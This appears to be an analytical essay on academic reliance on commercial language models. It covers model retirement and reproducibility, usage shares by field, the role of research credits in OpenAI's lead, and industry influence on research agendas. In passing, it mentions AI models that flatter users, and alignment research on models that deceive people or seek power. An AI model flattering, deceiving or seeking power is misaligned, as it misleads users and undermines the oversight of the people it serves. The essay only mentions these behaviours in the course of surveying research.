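When researchers rely on one provider, its business decisions greatly affect whether others can repeat their published work. Companies usually deprecate a closed model, or announce that they will retire it, before they shut it down. Of the papers that used a closed model from the three companies, 71.6% used at least one version that had been deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that was no longer available by then. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used from these companies was still available.

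OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the retirement date for versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Governments can also interrupt access. Dong and colleagues mention a US government directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model.

The figures on retirement are less exact than the counts of papers because authors named the precise version in only 14% of their mentions of closed models. When a paper gave only a name like "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement dates for that family, reasoning that companies usually retire a whole family together. Retiring a model doesn't make earlier findings wrong. If the authors saved the model's answers, others can still check the analysis, though they can't run new prompts on the model.

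Missing code and data can be a bigger obstacle to reproducing a study than unavailable models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 software engineering papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, but only 18 of those seemed to come with usable code and data. The team tried to repeat those 18 studies and found 13 too incomplete. They ran the other five and could not fully reproduce any of them, although two seemed partly reproducible. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they say that none of the 85 studies were reproducible, because Angermeir and colleagues never tried to repeat the other 67.

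Researchers are also moving on from each model sooner. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through the papers that cited them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, compared with a year and a half for those released in 2023. The period in which use stayed above half its peak became 23% shorter with each later release year.

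Whether a model was open or closed made little difference to how long it stayed popular, although open-weight models are the only ones researchers can keep running for as long as they like.

### Science as a whole

Language processing is unusual because language models are its main subject. Trişović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked at all of science in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* and found that open-weight models dominated. They found 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks.

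Most of those papers didn't use the models they cited. To find the ones that did, the MIT team gave GPT-4.1 mini each citation with the surrounding sentences and had it classify whether the authors had only mentioned the model, used it unchanged or trained it further. The team corrected the totals for the classifier's mistakes. Counting citations alone would have overstated use by 160%.

In 2024, about 1.5% of all scientific publications used or adapted a foundation model. The share was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science, but only 1% in medicine. Since 2019, 78% of the models scientists adopted had been open-weight. Vision models, which analyze images, made up 62% of all use, and language models 25%. The most common choice in engineering, physics and medicine was ResNet, an image-recognition model, while biologists and chemists mostly used AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes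 of proteins.

However, from 2020 through 2023, use of closed models without further training grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open-weight models. At those rates, use of closed models would grow about 143-fold in three years, while use of open-weight models would nearly double. The difference is so large partly because closed models started from almost nothing. Trišović and colleagues, who place GPT-4 among models with more than 100 billion parameters, estimated that scientists had adopted models of that size fewer than 10,000 times in total even by 2024.

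Differences in field and date help explain why 78% of adopted models are open-weight while nearly half of recent language-processing papers use a closed model. Researchers looking for tumors in scans, for example, have had little reason to use a chatbot. The dates explain more of the difference, because the MIT data end in 2024 and the team calculated growth only to 2023, when many papers using GPT-4 had not yet come out.

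The two teams also measured different things. Suppose a paper tests GPT-4o and four open-weight models. It counts as a paper that used a closed model in the ACL audit, but in a count of adopted models, four of its five models are open-weight. The MIT team also counted BERT as open-weight, while Dong and colleagues put it in a separate group. This matters a great deal in linguistics, where BERT was the most common model and 85% of the models adopted since 2023 were open-weight.

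The MIT method probably also misses some use of closed models. It finds papers by following citations to the publication that introduced each model, but companies often introduce commercial models in blog posts. If a psychologist writes "we used ChatGPT" and cites nothing, the paper would not appear in the data. Neither study is wrong, but the 78% figure is weak evidence of which language models scientists are choosing now.

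An older count shows how the choice varies between fields. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Position: Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare*, searched the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers up to June 2024. They found 2,982 papers that named only closed language models, 2,283 that named only open ones and 933 that named both. These counts only roughly measure use, because a paper can name a model without using it and many papers name their models only in the main text. Closed models were especially popular in research on computers and society and on how people interact with computers, while machine learning researchers preferred open ones. Some of the research most concerned with AI's effects on people may therefore rely most on closed models.

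### Medicine, psychology, software engineering and safety

Medical researchers who evaluate language models mostly test ChatGPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies, of which 170 tested ChatGPT, 58 tested Google's Gemini or its predecessors, and only 25 tested any open-source model. *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education*, a smaller review, covers 21 studies. All of them include ChatGPT, while six include Gemini, five include DeepSeek and three include Claude.

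Many of these studies examine ChatGPT itself because patients may ask it for advice. That makes the concentration on ChatGPT easier to justify than it would be in studies that only need a tool for sorting text.

Researchers use open models more often when they build something. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* covers biomedical studies that use models to generate artificial data, such as invented patient records. In 40 of the studies, researchers used closed models directly, and in 19 they trained open ones further. In *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care*, GPT models made up 66% of the models in papers on societal impact but 36% in papers on new systems, where the open model BERT and its relatives were equally common.

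OpenAI's lead is smaller in mental health research. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, GPT-4 appeared in 24 of 41 studies, GPT-3.5 in 16, BERT and its derivatives in 9, and Llama in 8.

All these reviews are small compared with the literature. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. A review of 21 or even 187 studies on one topic can't represent them all, but OpenAI ranks first among providers of large language models in every review that names individual companies' models.

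Software engineering has moved toward closed models more clearly than language processing has. Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) read 177 papers from ICSE, the field's leading conference, for *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*. Between 2023 and 2025, the share using only open models fell from 69% to 27%. The share using only commercial models rose from 12.5% to 27%, and the share using both rose from 19% to 47%.

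Much of this shift was from an older kind of model to a newer one that happened to be closed, so it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers gave up models like Llama for GPT-4. Williams and colleagues counted older models as open, including CodeBERT, a version of BERT for computer code. CodeBERT was the most popular model in 2023, when it appeared in 34% of papers. By 2025 it appeared in 13%, while GPT-4 appeared in half. Even so, more than a quarter of the 2025 papers used only commercial models. At the main language-processing conferences that year, at most about 18% of papers used closed models without any open-weight large language model.

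For research on safety and social harms, the closest available count covers who tested the models, but not which companies' models they chose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources that evaluated models after their release. Outsiders produced 211, companies testing only their own models produced 17, and companies testing both their own and others' models produced 20. Outsiders do most of this published work, so it matters which models they can afford to test.

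### Who paid

None of these counts shows who paid for the models. The funding for an experiment on GPT-4o may have come from a research grant, the university, OpenAI's credits or a doctoral student's own money. A doctor who typed 50 questions into the free version of ChatGPT may have needed neither money nor credits.

Researchers don't always report how they accessed the model, either. The same model may be available from its developer, a cloud company or a reseller, and Dong and colleagues found that no major conference checklist includes a question about which provider authors used. OpenAI's research credits would directly affect only people who used OpenAI's own service. On joint papers, one well-funded group may pay for everyone. A paper with authors at three poor universities and one rich one could therefore look like evidence that access had spread, even if only the rich university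 had a budget.

Authors rarely explain their choice of model. Michaelov and colleagues say that researchers often choose between closed and more open models without examining or documenting the decision. Acknowledgments sometimes help explain the choice. Trišović and colleagues, for example, thank OpenAI for research credits, but a line of thanks doesn't show how much the credits were worth.

Costs are almost as hard to find. Only 18 of the 177 software engineering papers gave a monetary cost, and the highest was $3,000. Dong and colleagues want authors to report how many requests they sent and roughly what they spent. In their hypothetical example, a study sends 45,000 very short requests to GPT-4o for $11.25. If many real studies cost that little, credits can't have been decisive for them, but an experiment with long documents or reasoning models could cost hundreds of times as much.

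There is weak evidence that easier access increases use. Trišović found that, among models released in the same year, those available through an API were used more in scientific papers. The result was only marginally significant, and companies may offer APIs for the models they expect to be popular. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of free API access.

A survey by Williams and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on money. It received 57 responses from researchers who wrote the software engineering papers. Nearly all had used commercial models in the past year, and they reported spending between $200 and $50,000 on them. A typical $1,000 award would more than cover the smallest of these budgets but only 2% of the largest. More than half of the respondents didn't know whether they could keep paying.

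When asked how they would cover the future cost of commercial models, survey respondents named grants and other academic funding in 36% of answers, support from their institutions in 26%, and their own money in 12%. They named help from industry, such as free credits and collaboration, in 24%. For open models, they also named industry support, in 19% of answers. The answers describe plans rather than past payments, and people worried about costs may have been more likely to respond.

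## How much of the concentration can free credits explain?

Credits add to OpenAI's lead only when they result in papers that would not otherwise have used its models. Nobody has published a count of such papers, but simple arithmetic shows how many there would have to be. The share of a company's research use that credits explain is

*A* × *y* × *c* / *N*

Here *A* is the number of awards, *y* is the average number of papers per award, *c* is the fraction of those papers that would not have used the company's models without the credits, and *N* is the number of papers that used the models for any reason.

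Researchers have measured only *N*, which Dong and colleagues put at 19,619 for OpenAI's models in the ACL Anthology. The other values here are invented. If OpenAI gave 2,000 awards to language-processing researchers and half led to a paper, credits would have supported 1,000 papers. If half of those papers would have used OpenAI's models anyway, credits explain the other 500, or about 2.5% of the 19,619.

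| Invented case | Awards (*A*) | Papers per award (*y*) | Fraction that depended on credits (*c*) | Papers explained | Share of 19,619 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting values** | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 2.5% |
| **More and better-used awards** | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 13% |
| **Half, at the starting rates** | 39,200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9,800 | 50% |
| **Half, if every award produced a paper that depended on it** | 9,800 | 1 | 1 | 9,800 | 50% |

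At the starting rates, free credits would explain half of the papers only if OpenAI had given about 39,200 awards, nearly one for each of the 42,019 papers in the audit from 2023 onward. Every award would have to go to someone who publishes in the Anthology, because an award to a sociologist who publishes elsewhere adds nothing to this count.

*A* × *y* is the number of papers that had credits. So whatever *A* and *y* are individually, credits can directly explain half of OpenAI's use only if at least half of the papers using its models had them.

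OpenAI doesn't publish *A*. At $1,000 each, 39,200 awards would come to $39 million in credits, so cost alone doesn't rule out that many. But Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’* describes a similar, far smaller grant program, which began in 2023 and gave 200 university projects in 15 countries access to OpenAI's and other models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Even if each project had produced two Anthology papers that would not otherwise have used OpenAI's models, the program would explain only 400 papers, or 2%.

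Two papers per project may be roughly right. Microsoft's page on science and engineering projects lists 13 awards, nine of which have at least one related paper. One University of Michigan group has four papers. But these awards could be much larger than OpenAI's. The University of Illinois Chicago announcement *Mohan Zalake receives support from Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Model Research (AFMR) initiative* describes one that came with $20,000 in Azure credits. A $1,000 award probably leads to fewer papers.

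Williams and colleagues' survey suggests a higher figure, since help from industry made up 24% of software engineering researchers' answers about how they would pay for commercial models. If 24% of papers had credits, and half of those depended on them, credits would explain 12% of use. This estimate is generous because it treats plans as payments and counts every kind of industry help as credits.

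Credits might account for a sizable number of papers but explain little of OpenAI's lead over its closest rivals. Suppose that, without credits, all 500 papers in the starting example would have used only Google's or Anthropic's closed models. The number of closed-model papers without an OpenAI model would rise from 956 to 1,456, and OpenAI's share would fall from 95% to 93%. Credits could matter more for a smaller company. The same 500 papers would equal 15% of the 3,383 that used Anthropic's models, so a rival's generous program could make research less concentrated.

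The formula leaves out indirect effects. A student may choose GPT-4o because an earlier paper used it, and that paper may have depended on credits. If each of the 500 papers led one other group to use OpenAI's models, the explained share would double to about 5%. For the share to reach half, each paper would have to lead nearly 19 other groups to use them. An average that high seems unlikely, but a few early papers that released popular code could have had a large influence.

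### When $1,000 matters

The value of *c* depends on what a study costs and who would otherwise pay. Dong and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which GPT-4o classifies the positions people take in online political discussions. Its 45,000 calls, each using about 60 input tokens and 10 output tokens, would cost $11.25 in total, so a $1,000 award would pay for about 89 such studies.

Longer answers raise the bill a lot. If the same study used Claude Fable 5.2 at Anthropic's list prices, and the model produced 1,500 tokens of reasoning and answer per call, the bill would be about $2,720. The award would cover little more than a third of that.

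Tests of AI agents can cost far more. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and every step adds to the bill. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A $1,000 award would have covered 2.5% of that total.

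The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because it expected the runs to cost about $20,000, and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The project had credits from OpenAI, and its acknowledgments mention none from Anthropic. But Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much as GPT-5 per input token, so the price alone could explain the decision.

A smaller project might test just one new agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) estimates from the leaderboard's records that running one agent through seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. A single run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost as much as $2,829. A standard award would therefore cover testing a typical agent once, but not repeating the test to see how much the results vary.

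Researchers can reduce these costs without credits. Ndzomga found that running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the agents in nearly the same order. If costs fell in proportion, the $800 test would cost between $240 and $450. The method predicts exact scores less reliably, and somebody first has to pay for enough full tests to identify the useful tasks.

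These examples suggest that a $1,000 award changes model choice least for very cheap and very expensive studies. Almost anyone can pay for an $11 study, and a group planning a $40,000 one needs another source of money anyway. The award matters most when someone without a research budget, such as a doctoral student or a lecturer at a small college, plans a study costing a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

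If OpenAI succeeds in choosing people with little money, as it says it wants to, *c* could be close to 1 even though the awards are small. Defenders who say that some studies would be impossible without credits also assume a high *c*, so they can't easily argue that credits have no effect on which models researchers use, unless there are very few awards.

### Other reasons for OpenAI's lead

Among the models that Dong and colleagues matched to release dates, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came out around March 2022, a year before Anthropic's first Claude model and 14 months before Google's PaLM 2. During that year, researchers wrote code, prompts and teaching materials for OpenAI's API.

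Release dates can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 and the first Claude are both listed as released on March 14, 2023, yet GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 papers, nearly twice as many as all of Anthropic's models together. Researchers who already had working code for OpenAI's earlier models may have just changed the model name. The company totals cover the whole period from 2018 to 2026, so they don't show whether this advantage is fading.

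Public interest also gives researchers a reason to study OpenAI's products. In the ACL audit, 3,625 papers named "ChatGPT" as a model their authors had run. Some of these authors probably used the API and described it loosely, but others wanted to know how a widely discussed product behaved.

One project in Microsoft's program shows how popularity and free access can work together. In early 2023, Alice Oh and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology saw their students becoming very interested in ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's models, available to them through the program, to build a chatbot that answered students' questions about their English essays without writing the essays for them, and 213 students used it over a semester. ChatGPT's popularity had prompted the research before the program began. The team might have paid for OpenAI's models without the program,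 but Microsoft's account doesn't cover whether they would have.

Peer review may add pressure to use well-known models. If a reviewer asks why a paper doesn't include the latest GPT model, the easiest response is to add it. Dong and colleagues warn that expectations based on the newest models can cause otherwise sound work to be overlooked, and say that reviewers who request a larger or paid model should explain why the claim can't be judged without it. Their concern is plausible, but they didn't count how often reviewers make such requests, which could be done using the reviews that some conferences publish.

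Researchers' habits in building and running benchmarks are better documented. An agent depends on a scaffold, the code that gives the model its tools and instructions and controls each step. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds often contained code for particular models, and that companies used incompatible formats for the same functions. The team had to adapt the scaffolds and fix many bugs in the software that connects them to different APIs. When OpenAI dropped one setting from two of its models, several scaffolds stopped working, which suggests their developers wrote them with OpenAI's API in mind.

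These obstacles take staff time to overcome, which credits don't cover. Before the leaderboard team built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. A student who inherits a scaffold that works with GPT models might stay with those models even if another company offered $1,000 in credits. The scaffold can also affect the results. On one web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so a rival's model might do poorly partly because the researcher tested it with code that suited OpenAI's models.

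Universities can favor one company through the services they buy. The University of Oxford's *API Access*, a page the university has stopped updating, describes a central account through which researchers could use OpenAI's API. The university offered up to $50 of use over six months for exploring an idea, enough to cover four of the $11.25 studies. Larger projects paid for their own use. The center in charge of the account did not provide access to any other company's API.

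The enterprise agreements on Oxford's OpenAI account made it more secure for confidential data. A researcher analyzing private interviews might well have chosen OpenAI for this reason, since an account opened elsewhere would not have had the same agreements. The university paid for the account, so OpenAI's credits played no part. Oxford is only one example, and it is unclear how many universities have a similar arrangement.

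These causes can affect researchers who have never applied for credits, so they could explain more of OpenAI's large lead than credit awards could. But no study has measured how much each cause contributes, and credits may have strengthened some of them by helping early users write the code that others now reuse.

### Why Anthropic's smaller share proves little

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer $1,000 awards for research on AI, yet Anthropic's models appear in about a sixth as many papers as OpenAI's. This might suggest that credits have little effect, since awards of the same size should otherwise have produced a smaller gap.

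The comparison is weak because it matches the size of the awards but not their number. Anthropic might approve 20 or 500 of the thousands of applications it receives each month. The comparison is also weak because many of the 19,619 papers that used OpenAI's models are about subjects other than safety and alignment, and Anthropic would not have given these credits for that work.

The same sum also buys more research with some models than with others. At September 2025 prices, $1,000 bought 800 million input tokens on GPT-5 but 67 million on Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered cheaper models, so the practical difference depended on which models researchers needed.

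These programs are also not the only sources of free use. *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), a University of British Columbia notice, shows that Anthropic was already offering scientists up to $20,000 when it launched its science program. Some researchers received OpenAI's models through Microsoft instead. A fair comparison would need the total value of credits from every source, the number of recipients in each field and the dates of their awards. Even then, OpenAI's earlier start would make it hard to tell what effect the credits had.

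### What acknowledgments can and cannot show

An outsider can estimate how many papers had credits without knowing the number of awards. Dong and colleagues suggest searching the acknowledgments of the 19,619 papers for thanks to OpenAI. The count would be a minimum for *A* × *y*, because some authors don't mention their credits.

*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on African languages, found named supporters in only 412 of 1,902 papers (22%) from 2005 to 2025. The others either had no acknowledgments section or thanked people such as reviewers, volunteers and data annotators. The team used software to extract the supporters that authors had thanked, then checked the results by hand.

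A blank could therefore mean either that a paper had no outside support or that its authors didn't report it, and the survey can't distinguish the two. Authors may have forgotten a small award, run out of space or decided that $1,000 in credits wasn't worth mentioning.

OpenAI is named as a supporter of 21 papers and Google of 47, while Anthropic isn't on the list. If the papers without named supporters had the same mix of support as the others, OpenAI would have supported about 97 papers, or 5% of the total. But the survey goes back to 2005, a decade before OpenAI existed, so its share of recent papers could be much higher.

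Belay and colleagues also counted funding, computing hardware and access to models together, so the support behind Google's 47 papers might include cash grants and free hardware as well as API credits. The survey didn't record which models each paper used, so it can't show whether authors who thanked OpenAI were more likely to use its models. A better search would record the kind of support, the company that gave it and every model in the paper.

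Even a detailed acknowledgment isn't enough to determine *c*. Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits "to evaluate their models", and their leaderboard includes four models from OpenAI and five from its competitors. A general leaderboard would have been much less useful without OpenAI, so the team would probably have found the money to test at least one OpenAI model anyway. The credits may have affected how many OpenAI models the team tested and how often, but it would be a mistake to count this paper as one that the credits caused.

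Researchers could ask a random sample of authors whether they used credits, to estimate how many papers leave them unacknowledged. If half of the authors who used credits did not mention them, the true number of papers with credits would be about twice the number found by searching.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

The companies could estimate *c* by following applicants who narrowly won or missed an award. Suppose 60% of the winners' later papers use the company's models, compared with 45% of the papers by those who just missed out. The estimated effect of an award would be 15 percentage points. Dividing 15 by 60 gives 0.25, so about a quarter of the winners' papers that used the models would not have used them without the award.

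This works only if the reviewers rank or score applications and the two groups are otherwise similar. Comparing all winners with all rejected applicants would be less useful, because the winners may have had more experience or better ideas. Some rejected applicants would also apply again or buy access, as Anthropic invites them to do. Only the two companies have the records needed to account for this.

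Researchers can also make comparisons based on when credits are awarded and when they expire. Because OpenAI reviews applications only once a quarter, two similar researchers who apply a few weeks apart may receive their credits three months apart. If a recipient stops using OpenAI's models soon after the credits expire, the credits were probably important. If the recipient pays to continue, the award may have created a lasting habit, or the recipient may have been willing to pay all along. Comparing recipients with similar unsuccessful applicants would help separate these explanations.

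Outsiders could check whether published papers changed after a company changed its program. OpenAI reopened its program on February 3, 2025, with the next review due in March. Recipients could wait up to four weeks for their credits, and a paper might take many months to write and publish, so any effect would have appeared gradually from late 2025.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because use of OpenAI's models was also changing for other reasons. It would be better to compare the change among researchers who were likely to benefit from the program with the change among similar researchers who already had money for API use. If the share of papers using OpenAI's models rose from 50% to 58% in the first group and from 60% to 64% in the second, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or four percentage points. This assumes that the share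 would have changed by the same amount in both groups if OpenAI had kept the program closed.

That assumption would be hard to defend for early 2025. According to the dates in Dong and colleagues' audit, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new models within four weeks of the reopening. Researchers with larger budgets may have tried those models sooner. The effect of a few thousand awards could also be too small to distinguish from normal changes in a field that publishes thousands of papers a year.

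Anthropic's July 2024 revision of its program provides a more useful comparison group. The earlier instructions, *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, didn't specify an amount, while the revised program gives $1,000, but only for safety and alignment. If credits mattered, use of Claude should have risen more in papers on these topics than in papers on other topics, such as machine translation.

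However, Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, and it became the Claude model that appears in the most Anthology papers. Use of Claude would probably have risen in both groups even without credits. The comparison would account for that as long as the new model appealed equally to both groups. Safety researchers may have had other reasons to choose Claude, such as Anthropic's own safety research, so it would help to check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the change.

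Outsiders may be able to learn more from Microsoft's program. It has ended, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, but Microsoft has left pages online that name lead researchers, describe their projects and list some related papers. Someone could count the models in these researchers' papers before, during and after their awards, and compare the counts with those for similar researchers without awards. Microsoft doesn't name the unsuccessful applicants, so the comparison group would have to be researchers in the same fields with a similar history of model use.

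Microsoft's awards were larger and its choice of models was wider, so it would be risky to apply the result directly to OpenAI's $1,000 program. Some groups may also have kept free access after the program ended by moving to Microsoft's newer initiative on AI agents. But if these groups' use of OpenAI's models hardly changed even with much larger awards, it would be difficult to argue that $1,000 awards explain much of OpenAI's lead.

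## Do academics end up studying the questions developers prefer?

Credits could change what academics ask about AI models even if they hardly change which models academics use. Nobody has compared the questions award holders study with those of similar researchers without awards. Existing studies compare university papers to company papers, or papers with industry ties to papers without them. They show that companies and universities share many interests, and that both largely ignore some serious risks.

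### What universities and companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to identify 1,178 about safety or reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. After they divided joint papers by the number of authors at each institution, safety made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'.

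A language model then used each safety paper's title and abstract to assign the paper to one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, ethics and bias, interpretability, privacy and security, policy, the safety of AI agents, and risks that appear after release. The broad alignment category included work on preventing models from deceiving people or seeking power, but also work on making them more helpful, which any company selling a model would want.

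The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and testing, while universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or income. The continued academic work on ethics and bias is evidence that companies do not fully determine what academics study, although academics might have done more of it without industry's influence.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight areas where deployed models could do serious harm. Dividing their counts by each group's total number of papers gives these rates:

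| Area | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| **Misinformation, spam and phishing** | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| **Finance** | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| **Factual and coding errors** | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| **Flattery, persuasion and addiction** | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **Advertising and hiring** | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Audits, standards and disclosure** | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
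| **Copyright** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Together, these areas account for about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Universities did more work on medicine and misinformation, while companies devoted twice the share of their papers to errors that make a product less useful. The two groups are nearly the same in the last four rows. None of the papers on models' influence over behavior dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

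The low numbers partly reflect the search terms. The medical search used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about patients that contained none of those words. Chen and colleagues found thousands of clinical studies of language models, so medicine as a whole has not neglected them. The comparison is better evidence of differences between the two groups than of how much research exists.

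*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found a similar gap by searching the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine learning and language processing conferences. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with the effects of generative AI on users' thinking or mental health. Two of these were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing because a machine does the work. The companies' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 also contained little about these risks. Factual errors and discrimination were prominent in both the documents and the papers.

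These conferences mostly publish technical work, and Chalkidis and Søgaard review studies of deskilling and addiction published elsewhere. So the gap is mainly among the people who build and test models. It still matters because they are the ones who would have to design a chatbot that encourages people to think for themselves or take a break.

### Why similar topics would not prove steering

Even if universities and companies studied exactly the same topics, credits might not be the cause. Academics who want to understand AI have to study the systems that exist, and companies build most of them. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. If a new model turns out to flatter its users, for example, both its developer and independent researchers have good reason to find out why.

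The two groups also share staff and training. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between their five companies and six universities, but noted that experts constantly move between them. Collaboration is common in language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers and found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of them. Only 2.68% had industry authors alone, so about a quarter of all papers combined industry and other affiliations. The share with an industry author peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. This share was higher at the main conferences EMNLP (35%) and ACL (32%) than at workshops (18%).

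A professor who writes papers with Google engineers may come to share their interests without receiving any credits. Universities can also influence companies. Strauss and colleagues trace much of the companies' interest in alignment to ideas about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and argue that these ideas later spread to universities. But they also say two academics, Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, connected those ideas to technical work. An alignment paper from Berkeley could therefore address a question that academics helped raise.

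Some topics are also easier to publish on. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that researchers can often recognize a hateful answer from its text and have plenty of datasets to test for it. Addiction develops over many conversations and is harder to measure. They list five possible reasons for the neglect of deskilling and addiction: regulation, companies' incentives, how visible a harm is, the appeal of easy progress, and industry's capture of academic research. They acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception, so it can't establish how much capture contributes.

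Academics may also avoid questions about real-world use because they lack the data. Companies can see what millions of users ask and how the model replies, while outsiders usually see only a few old or heavily summarized collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues regard this lack of access as a major cause of the gap. API credits pay for answers to a researcher's own prompts but give no access to other people's conversations.

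Credits could affect which questions academics study even if the company had no preferred topics. Suppose a psychologist could study how a chatbot responds to 5,000 invented messages from lonely people, or how using it for six months affects 200 actual lonely people. An award might cover the whole cost of the first study but only a small part of the second, because she would also have to recruit and pay volunteers. She might choose the first just because it would be free. This is an inference from what credits buy, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

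Timing could provide better evidence than similarity alone. OpenAI's topic list has hardly changed, so it offers little to compare, but Anthropic's call for rare disease projects has a clear date, July 2026. If rare disease research using AI later grows faster among scientists new to these diseases, especially award holders, that would suggest the call redirected some of them.

### Industry money in AI research

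Direct company funding is easier to trace than shared interests because many papers acknowledge it. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, used these acknowledgments to study 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies funded 10% of the papers, public and nonprofit organizations funded 51%, and the rest listed no funder. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

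Company-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. This could give companies' preferred topics more influence than the number of papers suggests. However, companies may choose researchers who were already successful, and they often fund the tools and datasets that other researchers cite.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but this comparison is less reliable than comparing the medians. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 of them from the past five years had at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893. A smaller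 group also tends to do better on this measure, because the index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers.

Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2% more than average, and Gnewuch and Ruas describe this tendency as growing. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers cited their own kind even more disproportionately. Company-funded papers also drew on nearly as wide a range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. These figures are weak evidence that company-funded research is unusually insular or that companies narrow the research they pay for.

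Neither Gnewuch and Ruas nor Bosten and Kleinberg measured credits. Gnewuch and Ruas acknowledge that support can include access to models, but they counted only named funders. Their data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so exclude most of the period in which academics have relied on commercial language models.

### Company ties in social media research

Social media research is a closer parallel to credit programs because academics there also depend on the companies they study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) asked whether papers with company ties covered different subjects from independent ones. They examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and counted a paper as tied if at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta,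 X, Google or Microsoft.

About half the articles had such a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles by shared references, which produced five topics. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behavior and social networks. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves shape what happens.

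The difference matters because misinformation research tends to look for the problem in users' choices, while platform research is more likely to find it in a company's product. Scientific interest doesn't easily explain why there were nearly twice as many misinformation papers as platform papers, since the misinformation papers received half as many citations each.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' priorities or supported people whose priorities already suited them. Selection alone can still change what a field publishes. Suppose 50 researchers study users, 50 study platforms, and each publishes two papers a year. If a company's support lets each researcher in the first group publish three, the field produces 150 papers on users and 100 on platforms. The share of papers on users rises from 50% to 60%, even though nobody has changed topic.

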